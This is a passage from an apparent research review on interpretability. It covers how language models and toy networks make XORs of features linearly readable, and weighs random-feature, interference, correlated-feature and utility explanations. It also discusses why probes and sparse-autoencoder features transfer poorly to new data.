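A follow-up from the same senior researcher found that the choice of loss matters. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the extra connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, the network still learned half of the outputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 26 times lower than that of the best baseline without superposition.

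Each input activated five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the choice of neurons identified the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity caused by one input and moved it to another input's neurons. The network's largest output then switched to the one for the second input in every pair they tested. This encoding resembles the random-subset construction, although the task involved continuous values and no ANDs.

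These results show that training can produce computation in superposition, but that a small change in the objective can prevent it. The evidence from language models is less direct. When Newgas published the universal-AND results in 2025, there was no solid example of such a circuit in a real language model. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which small changes to an activation barely affected the output. An error-correcting network would behave that way, but they consider this only weak evidence.

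## Random features, kernels and useful features as alternatives

A linear probe can read an XOR if the average activations of the four conditions do not lie in one plane, so any explanation has to account for what moves them out of it. Hoagy proposes that interference between properties that share attention heads or neurons does this. There are three main alternatives. The XORs could be a side effect of any wide nonlinear layer, trained or not. They could come from adding up weak signals from features that the model learned for other purposes. Or the model may compute XORs because its task requires them.

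### Random features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed random features in 2007 as a way to approximate kernel methods with less computation. A kernel K(x, y) measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of two longer lists of numbers, one computed from each input. A linear classifier on the longer lists can draw curved boundaries between the original inputs, but the lists may be infinitely long. Rahimi and Recht instead passed each input through a fixed set of nonlinear functions with random weights and trained only a linear readout. As the number of functions grows, the average product of their outputs for x and y approaches K(x, y). A probe on a random layer is therefore an approximate kernel classifier. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) notes this correspondence for two-layer networks of finite width.

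For a ReLU layer without biases, whose weights come from a standard normal distribution, the kernel is

K(x, y) = |x||y| × (√(1 − u²) + u(π − arccos u)) / 2π,

where u is the cosine of the angle between x and y. As a series in u, this is

K(x, y) = |x||y| × (1 + πu/2 + u²/2 + u⁴/24 + …) / 2π.

The u² term makes XORs readable. Suppose the input has n properties, each coded as +1 if it holds and −1 if it does not. Then u = x·y/n, and

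(x·y)² = n + 2 × Σ (xᵢxⱼ)(yᵢyⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

Apart from the constant, this is a dot product between two lists of pairwise products. The product xᵢxⱼ is −1 when exactly one of the two properties holds, so each list contains the XOR of every pair of properties.

A random ReLU layer therefore encodes every pairwise XOR, but each only weakly. On average, the constant term supplies about 32% of the squared output, the single properties together 50%, and the pairwise products together 16%. With 1,000 properties, each property supplies 0.05%, and each of the 499,500 XORs supplies about 1,600 times less than that. Like Hoagy's account, this predicts that XORs will be much less salient than the properties they combine.

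### Why redundancy mattered

The kernel shows how much redundancy helped in Roger's random layers. Repeating the entries doesn't change the cosine between two vectors, so a vector made of 50 copies of 20 entries has the same kernel, up to scale, as the 20 entries alone. Each XOR then has a share of about 0.08%, roughly 2,600 times its share with 1,000 independent entries.

The same-sign readout's error for random layers, roughly 3s/√d, leads to the same conclusion. Roger's entries were always +1 or −1, so s is the number of distinct entries. With a single layer of 5,000 neurons, this readout would classify an XOR correctly about 51% of the time for 1,000 independent entries and about 90% of the time for 20 repeated ones. Roger used ten blocks and a fitted probe, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

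More generally, if properties A and B account for shares p_A and p_B of the input's squared length, their XOR accounts for about p_A × p_B/π of the output's squared length. A itself accounts for p_A/2 of it. Doubling both p_A and p_B makes the XOR's share four times as large.

This suggests how a random-feature explanation could be consistent with Marks's control with shuffled weights. Training may amplify properties such as the speaker's name and the presence of "not" until ordinary nonlinear layers make their XOR readable, even if the model never learns anything about that pair. Both properties were prominent in Marks's principal components. But this does not show that they made up much of the activation's total length, because his texts varied in few other respects and principal components leave out whatever all the texts have in common. A direct test would be to take activations from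 a layer where the XOR is not yet readable, pass them through a new random layer, and compare the result with the output of the model's own next layer.

### What sparsity adds

The universal-AND theorem for random weights is a random-feature result, because the hidden weights are random and only the readout depends on the pair of features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* acknowledges the resemblance to Rahimi and Recht's work but points out that the earlier results assume fewer underlying features than dimensions, whereas superposition requires more.

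The kernel shows why sparsity makes this possible. If features are coded as 1 or 0, x·y is the number of active features that two inputs share. Its square is that number plus twice the number of pairs of shared features. For example, two inputs that share only A and B give 4 = 2 + 2 × 1. An input with s active features has a squared length of s, so each active feature supplies 1/s of it, however many features are absent. If three features are active, each supplies a third, whether there are three possible features or 100,000. The total number of features matters mainly because more readouts have to work at once, and this raises the required width only logarithmically.

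For this theorem, random features and superposition are compatible explanations. They differ when there are few features and many dimensions, because random features can still produce XORs there without superposition. In the blog post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas similarly concludes from toy networks that mixing the inputs helps computation even when the network doesn't have to store them in a narrow layer.

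The geometry of the inputs matters as well as their number. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) proves that two random ReLU layers can, with high probability, make two whole classes linearly separable, including unbounded ones. Each class must be a finite union of convex regions, with a gap between any two regions of opposite classes and a further condition on their directions. The sufficient width grows at most linearly with the dimension of the space spanned by the differences between regions, but it can grow exponentially with the square of the ratio of the regions' distance from the origin to the smallest gap. If a shuffled language model's activations differ only slightly between conditions, relative to their length, this guarantee may require an enormous layer. Marks's negative result is therefore compatible with the theorem.

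### XORs of three or more properties

The series for the ReLU kernel has no u³ term, and it has no higher odd powers either. The reason is that a ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, use this split to explain why the odd part of a two-layer ReLU network without biases is just a linear function. (A function is odd if flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output.)

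It follows that no readout of such a layer can compute a three-way XOR on ±1 inputs. Let f(x) be the score of a probe on the layer's output. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, flipping every input changes the score by

f(x) − f(−x) = v·x,

where v is a fixed vector. The probe's own threshold cancels. A three-way XOR is true when an odd number of the three properties hold, and flipping all three reverses it. A correct probe would thus give f(x) and f(−x) opposite signs, and v·x would be positive exactly when the XOR is true. But then v would be a linear probe for the three-way XOR on the original inputs, and no such probe exists if all combinations occur. The argument holds at any width, and for trained weights as well as random ones. It doesn't affect two-way XORs, which stay the same when both properties flip.

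The pattern reverses with tanh, an S-shaped function that is odd. The scores f(x) and f(−x) then always add to the same constant, but a correct probe for a two-way XOR would need both to be positive on some inputs and both negative on others. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reaches the corresponding conclusion for random-feature regression, where a tanh network learns nothing about targets of even degree.

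The same paper notes that a bias in the first layer removes these restrictions. Holzmüller and Schölpple show that adding another layer also removes them for ReLU networks. However, *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) reports that random ReLU features express three-way products only weakly, even with biases. In one of its experiments, the target was x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₀ was always 1 during training, so the model could fit either term with or without x₀. It learned the two-way product x₁x₂ for the first term and the four-way product x₀x₃x₄x₅ for the second, avoiding a three-way product both times even when the alternative had a higher degree.

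A bias may also fail if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Liu and Yang divide three-dimensional space into its eight octants, keep the points whose coordinates all have absolute value at least 1, and label each octant by the product of the coordinates' signs. This is a three-way XOR on unbounded regions. No single ReLU layer of finite width can separate the two classes, even with biases, because a fixed bias becomes negligible far from the origin and the parity problem returns. A suitable network with two hidden layers can separate them.

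These parity results probably don't apply directly to language models. Language models have many layers, and their activations usually have a component common to all texts, which acts like a bias. The MLP layers of LLaMA-2-13B also compute pairs of linear functions of their input, apply a smooth variant of ReLU to one of each pair, and multiply the two together. This produces three-way products even without a bias.

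A more general reason to expect multi-way XORs to be rare is Shah's suggestion that incidental XORs become less readable as they combine more properties. The ReLU kernel supports this for even numbers of properties. With n properties in total, a four-way XOR's share of the output is roughly n² times smaller than a two-way XOR's. The factor is about 300 for 20 properties and a million for 1,000. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) proves a weak version for wide random networks with ±1 inputs: the signal never grows as XORs combine more properties, if XORs of even and odd numbers of properties are considered separately.

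The fading need not be strong. The same paper describes a 32-layer random network with an S-shaped activation function and large weights in which all odd-order XORs had equal strength, so a seven-way XOR was as strong as a single property. It also found that higher-order XORs take up their largest share of the output at greater depths. By contrast, *Deep Equals Shallow* finds that in random ReLU networks with three or more layers, the signal for very high degrees falls at the same rate whatever the depth, apart from constants. The decay that Shah expected is plausible for language models, but it depends on the activation function and the scale of the weights. Nobody appears to have measured it by probing a language model for three-way XORs.

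### Correlated useful features

Marks's preferred explanation depends on learning but does not require XORs to be useful to the model. The model learns many features because they help it predict text. Some of these features happen to be more or less common when A and B both hold than the separate effects of A and B would predict. A probe combines these small deviations into a usable estimate of A AND B, from which it obtains the XOR.

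The excess must be measured relative to what the separate effects of A and B add up to. Suppose a feature is present in 20% of texts with neither property, 40% of those with only A, 30% of those with only B and 50% of those with both. It is correlated with A, with B and with their conjunction, but 50 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 0, so the separate effects fully account for how often it appears in texts with both, and it does not help decode the XOR. If it were present in 60% of the texts with both, the excess would be 10 percentage points.

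The number of such features a probe needs depends mainly on this excess, g. If the features are otherwise independent and the probe reads A and B perfectly, it needs about 87σ²/g² features for 99% accuracy, where σ is the standard deviation of a single feature. With an excess of 0.1, this is more than 2,000 features, as in the earlier example. If each feature is instead present in 60% of the texts with both properties and 40% of the rest, about 520 are enough. If those rates are 75% and 25%, about 65 are enough.

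Independence is a demanding assumption because features of text tend to occur together, and averaging doesn't remove noise that they share. With an excess of 0.1 and an average correlation of 0.01 between features, an equally weighted sum could not get above about 69% accuracy, however many features it included. To reach 99%, the average correlation would have to be below about 0.0005. A probe could do better if it could read the shared cause and subtract it. Still, these figures support Marks's doubt that enough such features exist. He also thought it would be surprising if a few features with very little noise supplied the signal.

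The explanation accounts for the failure of the shuffled network, which has no useful features. Unlike the random-feature account, it also predicts that how well an XOR probe works should depend on the kind of text. Features that track "Alice" and "not" together in sentences about cities may not do so in recipes, so a probe trained on one should work poorly on the other. Marks's inputs with random text before "true" and "banana" show that the XOR is readable in varied text, but he did not test whether a probe trained on one kind of text works on another.

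This account overlaps with superposition but doesn't depend on it. Superposition lets the model represent more features, but the signal comes from what those features mean, whereas in Hoagy's account it comes from how the model computes A and B.

### XORs that later layers need

Shah called explanations in which XORs serve a purpose "utility explanations". Training may favor computing XORs in advance, because later layers can then read any Boolean function of A and B. The properties themselves would still be more salient, because they are useful more often and the model gives them larger weights. XORs of many properties would rarely be useful, so the model would never learn them. Shah expected both utility and incidental effects to play some part.

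Marks objected that the particular XORs he tested did not look useful. A utility explanation therefore has to say that the model learned a general procedure, something like "compute many XORs", that doesn't select the useful ones in advance. But a model that applied this procedure repeatedly would also compute XORs of XORs, unless it had some way to distinguish original properties from derived ones. Shah thought larger weights for the original properties might be enough. Shah's point about negation suggests a narrower procedure, in which the model computes XORs only with "not" and uses some of them. That could explain "Alice" XOR "not", but it wouldn't explain "true" XOR "banana".

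Another participant in the discussion proposed that the model computes XORs mainly for its most salient features. The XORs of all pairs of 50 features would need 1,225 directions, which would fit easily in a layer with 5,120. Marks doubted that the truth of a statement would be among the 50 most salient features, but he was willing to accept the proposal with a somewhat larger number of features.

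Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that computing unneeded XORs might be a sensible strategy. The early layers of a transformer have no summary of the task from previous steps, so they cannot compute only the combinations that later layers will need. They could instead compute many complicated functions, and later layers could use whichever ones help. Gwern compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network transforms the input and training changes only the readout. If this is right, training that encourages sparsity should remove most unused XORs, as should distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Deleting the XORs from a trained model should also make it worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

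Newgas proposes a reason why the model might not need to learn each pair separately. A network that has to compute some ANDs gains accuracy by spreading each one over all its neurons, because the errors average out. If two unrelated groups of inputs each require ANDs, one shared circuit may serve both groups. A probe can then read XORs between a member of one group and a member of the other, although the network never combines them. The circuit would exist because it is useful, but the XORs across groups would be a side effect.

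It is hard to show that a feature has no use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways training can create a feature at a given position in the text. The feature may directly help predict the next token. It may help with predictions at later positions, which can retrieve it through attention. Or it may help elsewhere in the text and appear at this position only because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

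They blocked the last two routes separately in small transformers. In one task, each sequence began with a random part and continued with the tokens that had most often followed "A" in that part. During the random part, knowing that the preceding token was "A" could not help predict the next one. Standard models still represented this fact, but linear probes recovered it much less well from models with both indirect routes blocked.

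A model trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. Rofin and colleagues separated squares that affected the legal next moves from squares that did not. For the squares that did not, the direct influence of next-move prediction was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the two indirect influences were positive. Probes could also read these squares, though less accurately than the others.

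An XOR with no apparent use at the final period of a sentence might therefore have a use elsewhere. All three routes still require it to be useful somewhere or to be a by-product of something useful. Researchers could use the method to test this by training some small models with the indirect routes open and others with them blocked, then comparing how well probes read arbitrary XORs. If probes did much worse on the models with blocked routes, that would favor utility over random features as the explanation.

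### Probes on untrained transformers

Recent work confirms that probes can read a lot from random transformers, but it also supports Marks's distinction between properties of words and combinations of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used linear probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 movie-review sentences from BERT, an early language model, and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Much of the information needed for these tasks is already in the individual words, and random layers preserve it.

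*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports the opposite result for a task that requires computation. Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly had to follow a permutation, a list of which node leads to which, for several steps. Probes could read intermediate nodes in trained models, but in an untrained model their accuracy stayed within 0.008 of chance for every step and layer. Like an XOR of two words, the intermediate nodes depend on how parts of the prompt relate to one another, although following a permutation is considerably harder than computing an XOR.

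Although neither study tested XORs, together they make it less surprising that Marks's shuffled network preserved "Alice" and "not" without preserving their XOR. It would be useful to repeat his experiment by training probes on many randomly initialized copies of a current model and varying how prominent the two words are. According to the kernel, the XOR's signal should grow with the product of the two words' shares.

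### What each account predicts

The accounts predict the same results on some tests, especially the size of the margin, so those tests provide little evidence about which account is right. In the table, "interference" refers to Hoagy's proposal.

| Test | Random features | Interference | Correlated useful features | Utility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained or shuffled weights | Readable if the layer is wide and each property has a large share | Possible if the network carries both properties through shared parts | Not readable | Not readable | Marks's shuffled network did not beat the 75% baseline |
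| More features active at once | Harder to read | More overlap, so possibly a stronger signal, but also more noise | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Newgas's toy networks tended towards cruder solutions from about ten active inputs |
| Redundant properties | Much easier to read | Easier if several heads or neurons carry each property | Slightly easier | Not needed | Roger's random layers needed redundancy |
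| Layer depth | Can appear after one nonlinear layer | Grows as shared computations accumulate | Appears once the useful features exist | Appears before the layers that use it, or early on in Gwern's version | Varied by layer in the Amazon test; last layer only in Pythia-70M |
| Three-way XORs | Usually much weaker; absent from one bias-free ReLU layer with ±1 inputs | Probably weaker | Readable only with suitable correlations | Absent unless useful | No direct test in a language model |
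| Margin | Small | Small | Small | Small for rarely used XORs, larger for useful ones | XOR visible only from about the sixth principal component |
| Removing the XOR direction | Little effect on output | Little effect on output | Some damage to the features that supply the signal | Worse predictions where the model uses the XOR | No direct test |

The results on depth don't clearly favor any account. Gwern's version predicts that XORs appear early. Another participant expected later layers to have more general-purpose representations, and accuracy therefore to be lower before layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. The result from Pythia-70M fits the second prediction better, but it comes from a very small model.

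Hoagy proposes a toy experiment that increases the number of features a network has to learn. If the width and the number of active inputs stay fixed, the experiment could distinguish his account from the random-features explanation. Newgas's results do not distinguish the two, because Newgas varied the number of active inputs instead.

Removing parts of a network is a better way to find out which features are useful. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, trained small ReLU networks to classify poker hands, a task on which a linear classifier does little better than chance. The networks solved it by folding the data into unused dimensions. For some neurons, the distribution of responses to a single class of hands had two separate peaks, a sign that the neuron had learned a useful fold. In untrained networks, the distribution was close to normal, with a single peak. Silencing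 ten of the neurons with two peaks reduced accuracy much more than silencing ten others.

For an XOR in a language model, the corresponding test would silence the neurons that contribute most to the probe and measure the effect on both the probe and the model's predictions. If the XOR is a random by-product, many neurons should each contribute a little, and silencing the top ones should change the predictions only slightly more than silencing similar neurons does. If later layers use the XOR, the predictions should get worse mainly on texts where the XOR matters. In a related measurement on Google's language model Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues removed features found by a sparse autoencoder one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The same comparison for an XOR direction would also detect uses that appear only later in the text.

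## Probe directions and dictionary features

If many arbitrary labelings are decodable, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the labeled property. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and put a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* extends this caution to prominent directions and to the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. Even random layers make unused ANDs readable, so a direction that explains 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept, and the model may not use every SAE feature.

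### Two ways to find a direction

Training a probe on labeled examples picks whatever weights separate the two groups, and the resulting direction can sum small contributions from thousands of features. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares such a probe with a simpler axis for truth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The axis, which involved no classifier training, reached 0.938, and the probe reached 0.989. The probe uses information that the axis doesn't capture, some of which may not be about truth.

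An SAE starts without labels. It rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum Dh, where the columns of D are the directions of the dictionary features and h lists their activities, most of them zero. A common training objective is to minimize

½|x − Dh|² + λ × (the sum of the activities),

where λ is the price of activity. A direction gets an entry if it helps to rebuild many activations cheaply, whether or not it matches anything a researcher would think to label.

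Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that if an activation is the sum of a few feature vectors, as in sparse packing, a probe for a single feature should score close to zero on most tokens of ordinary text and clearly above zero only where the feature is active. In practice, most tokens get non-negligible scores. He suggested that the probe may be responding to several features at once, or that the feature may be active throughout the texts. Summing features easily produces this pattern. If a probe adds up 1,000 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, about ten are active on a typical token, and only about one token in 23,000 has none active.

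### Why an XOR may have no dictionary entry

A probe can read a direction almost perfectly even if the activations vary too little along it for an SAE to give it an entry. Suppose an XOR shifts the activation by c along a direction perpendicular to all the other entries. An entry with activity h would leave a loss of ½(c − h)² + λh, which is smallest at h = c − λ if c is larger than λ, and at h = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.1, a shift of 0.05 gets no entry. But if the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, a probe still classifies 99.4% of inputs correctly, because its threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from each group's mean.

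An SAE may represent larger shifts with other dictionary entries. Let φ_A and φ_B be the vectors for A and B, and let δ be the extra vector that appears when both hold. The vectors for "neither", "A only", "B only" and "both" are then 0, φ_A, φ_B and φ_A + φ_B + δ. An SAE can reconstruct all four exactly with entries for A, B and their conjunction, or with entries for A, B and their XOR. The conjunction dictionary uses one active entry for "A only", one for "B only" and three for "both", while the XOR dictionary uses two for each.

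Suppose A and B are independent and each holds in half of the texts. A dictionary with entries for A, B and their conjunction has 1.25 active entries on average, while one with entries for A, B and their XOR has 1.5. If each holds in 5% of texts, the averages are 0.10 and 0.20. An SAE that limits the number of active entries should therefore be more likely to learn the conjunction, and a probe can then compute the XOR from three entries as A + B − 2AB. If the trace of the conjunction is spread over many features, as in Marks's preferred explanation, the probe has to combine more entries. Dictionary size is also a constraint, since 1,000 features have 499,500 pairwise XORs and many dictionaries have only 16,384 entries.

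The prediction, which remains open, is therefore that most arbitrary XORs a probe can read have no dictionary entry of their own. A simple test would be to run Marks's texts through an SAE and find the single entry that best predicts the XOR. On balanced data, an entry for A or for B would be 50% accurate, and an entry for their conjunction 75%. An entry that scored well above 75% would count against the prediction.

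### Why decodable XORs should make probes fail

Marks found his result alarming because it seemed to imply that probes should hardly ever work on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for property a on texts where property b never holds. In those texts, a XOR b has the same value as a, so both fit the labels equally well. In texts where b holds, a XOR b is the opposite of a. If the directions for a and a XOR b are equally salient, the probe gives them equal weight, and its accuracy falls to 50% on texts with b.

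Almost any two datasets, such as movie reviews and product reviews, differ in some property that is constant in the first. If models represented every XOR as strongly as its parts, a sentiment probe trained on one dataset should be useless on the other. But real probes often transfer fairly well and get worse gradually as the data become less similar.

The size of the effect depends on salience. Let the activation be +A along one direction when a holds and −A when it does not. Along a perpendicular direction, let it be +X when the XOR is true and −X when it is false. Where b is false, the texts with a are at (A, X) and those without it at (−A, −X). The maximum-margin probe, which leaves the widest gap between the groups, has weights (A, X), so the texts with a score

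A × A + X × X = A² + X².

Where b is true, the texts with a are at (A, −X) and score

A × A − X × X = A² − X².

Texts without *a* get the same scores with the opposite sign, so the probe is correct as long as X is less than A. It is at chance when X equals A, and its answers are reversed when X is larger. The score falls by 40% if X is half of A, and by 8% if X is a fifth of A.

This is a numerical example of one of Shah's replies to Marks, in which he argued that a more salient property can outweigh the flipped XOR, leaving every input correctly classified but with less confidence. He also raised the possibility that training gives the XOR almost no weight, though he doubted this was the explanation. The maximum-margin probe supports his doubt because it always gives the XOR some weight.

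When there is noise, the lower score makes the probe less accurate. For A = 2, X = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the probe is right on 98.7% of texts without b and 91.0% of texts with b. A probe that used only the direction for a would be right on 97.7% of both.

A probe can fail even when a is more salient than the XOR if the noise differs between their directions. With normally distributed noise, the best weights on the training data are A/σ_a² and X/σ_x², where A and X are the saliences of a and the XOR, and σ_a and σ_x are the noise levels along their directions. The score where b holds is then A²/σ_a² − X²/σ_x². Suppose A = 1 with noise of 0.5, and X = 0.2 with noise of 0.05. The score is 4 − 16 = −12, so the probe gives mostly wrong answers where b holds, although the XOR is only one fifth as salient as a.

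Such a probe has 20 times as much weight on the XOR as on *a*, and Newgas replies to Marks that ordinary training discourages weights that large. In the trained universal-AND network, reading an XOR takes much larger weights than reading a single input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights should favor the input. Newgas adds that the preference may reverse for some networks if the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares.

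With the typical weights in that network, X is about 0.35 of A, ignoring the other inputs. Suppose a maximum-margin probe for v₁ is trained where v₂ is absent, and scaled so that the score is 0 without v₁ and 1 with it. When v₂ is present, the scores rise to 0.48 and 1.35. The order is still right, but the lower score is only just below the threshold of 0.5. A slightly larger shift would put both scores above the threshold, which would reduce accuracy but leave the ranking perfect, so a transfer test should report both accuracy and ranking.

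Many weak XORs can also add up. Suppose 200 other properties are constant in the training texts, and the XOR of a with each has its own perpendicular direction with X = A/10. The training score is then A² + 200X² = 3A². Each property that changes in the new texts lowers the score by 2X², or 0.02A², so it falls to 2A² after 50 changes and reaches zero after 150. This would resemble the gradual decline that researchers usually see, although many other things could also cause it.

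Varied training data reduce the problem. If b holds in a fraction q of the training texts, independently of a, the difference between the group means along the XOR direction is 1 − 2q times what it is when b never holds, so it disappears at q = ½. Marks worried that no dataset can vary every property that a model represents.

Shah replied that this kind of failure was not new, because a and a XOR b are correlated in the training data. He compared it to a game-playing agent that trains with monsters almost always present and still collects shields when there are none. Marks agreed that one could describe it this way but thought XORs were harder to deal with, because a designer can change the game to break the link between shields and a high score, but there are far too many XORs to address each one. Shah expected arbitrary XORs to be too faint to matter much, and Marks thought researchers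 would mostly have to hope that he was right.

### Truth and negation

In Marks's transfer tests, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. Both results fit the formula if the model represents truth XOR "Alice" only faintly and truth XOR "not" more strongly.

For negation, A and X can be measured. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* takes the mean difference between true and false statements separately for plain statements (t_A) and negated ones (t_N). Their sum gives a general truth direction, and their difference gives the XOR direction. Let G be half the sum and P half the difference. Then

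t_A · t_N = |G|² − |P|²,

which is A² − X² again, and it holds even if G and P are not perpendicular.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at different layers of a language model. At layer 7, the XOR direction explained about 0.38 of the variance and the general truth direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the XOR direction. The formula implies that a probe trained on plain statements should give reversed answers on negated ones at layer 7, perform near chance at layer 12, and transfer well in later layers.

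For the city statements, this XOR is whether the city is in the named country, so it is not an arbitrary property. The order of the layers makes sense because, in the early layers, the XOR is the basic property from which truth is derived.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran the transfer test on eight Llama models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting a topic as a success if the AUC exceeded 0.5. This threshold is low, but if noise is similar in all groups, it is met exactly when A exceeds X.

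| Models | Topics on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat or instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Four kinds of probe, including a small neural network, gave nearly the same results on the more capable models, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. But Bao and colleagues tested each model at a single layer, 12 or 13 for the smaller ones. Some of the failures might therefore have occurred because the model had not finished combining the fact with the negation by that layer. As a control, they trained probes on a randomly initialized Llama-3.1-8B. AUC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

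### Packing alone can break a probe

A probe can fail on new data even if the activations contain no XORs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed this with synthetic activations made only of packed sums. Their smallest example packs three features, each with a strength between 0 and 1, into two dimensions. Each training example contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and each test example contains features 1 and 3. The label is whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

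With three unit vectors at 120°, a probe's effective weights on the features, v₁, v₂ and v₃, always sum to zero. A probe that classifies every combination of features 1 and 2 correctly must have v₂ = 0, and therefore v₃ = −v₁. This probe is perfect on both training pairs. On features 1 and 3, however, it outputs "yes" only when feature 1 exceeds feature 3 by more than 0.5, so its accuracy is 62.5% if the strengths are uniformly distributed. A probe on the unpacked list could set v₃ to zero and classify every pair correctly.

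The larger experiments had between 50 and 10,000 features. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes and several types of SAE with sparse coding, an older technique. An SAE computes its activities in one pass through a fixed encoder, while sparse coding solves the reconstruction problem from scratch for each activation, here with an iterative algorithm called FISTA.

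When sparse coding had the true feature vectors, its accuracy on new combinations was about 97% at every size, so packing hadn't destroyed the information. When sparse coding had to learn the vectors from data, it beat the linear probe with up to 500 features, by 92% to 83%, but fell behind at larger sizes. With 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training samples, it reached 88% and the probe 68%. Every SAE did worse than the probe in that setting, and more training data did not close the gap.

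The main weakness of the SAEs was their dictionaries. When an SAE's dictionary was kept and its encoder replaced with FISTA, the recovered activities still correlated only about 0.15 to 0.4 with the true features, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for sparse coding with its own learned dictionary. With 5,000 features and ten active, an SAE with ReLU units activated about 120 entries, of which only about one was correct. Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries, learned good directions with 100 features but not with 5,000, and sparse coding did not learn them at that size either.

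The linear readout recovered the features poorly in general, even though it predicted one label well. With 10,000 features, a linear map trained to predict all of them had an AUC of about 0.93 for the chosen label on new combinations, but its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true features.

The experiments on language models were less dramatic. They used eight text-classification datasets, including product reviews, news topics and programming languages.

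| Model | Sparse coding | SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its advantage over the probe was small, averaging about 0.2 percentage points for both models. The test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. The results show that sparse coding is practical on real activations, but the experiments did not test whether it handles new combinations better there.

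A probe's failure on new data is therefore weak evidence that the model represents XORs. One can compute δ from the four group means to tell the causes apart. If δ is zero, the failure must have another cause, such as interference from features that happened to correlate with the label in training.

### Dictionary features as classifiers

If SAEs recovered the model's own features, a classifier built from a few of them might avoid accidental combinations and transfer better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the dictionary features (usually 16 or 128) whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them.

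They then tested whether adding this method would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods and picked whichever did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. Adding SAE classifiers also brought no meaningful average improvement when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

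They also did worse than plain logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single dictionary feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The feature was a real regularity in the activations, but it was narrower than the concept.

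Other dictionary features tracked the wrong property. One that responded mainly to periods distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a period. Ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same flaw in the dataset.

To see whether irrelevant features explained the poor transfer, Kantamneni and colleagues had another language model rank eight features by relevance on each of three tasks. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than it had dropped when the data changed. They concluded that the features themselves often did not generalize to the new data.

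Barin-Pacela and colleagues read these results as a failure of current SAEs rather than of superposition, which fits their synthetic experiments. But nobody knows the true features of real activations, so it is hard to tell whether the dictionaries are poor or the model's concepts do not correspond to single sparse directions. Shi and colleagues mention another reason for caution: SAEs whose directions must stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

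### Checking whether the model uses a feature

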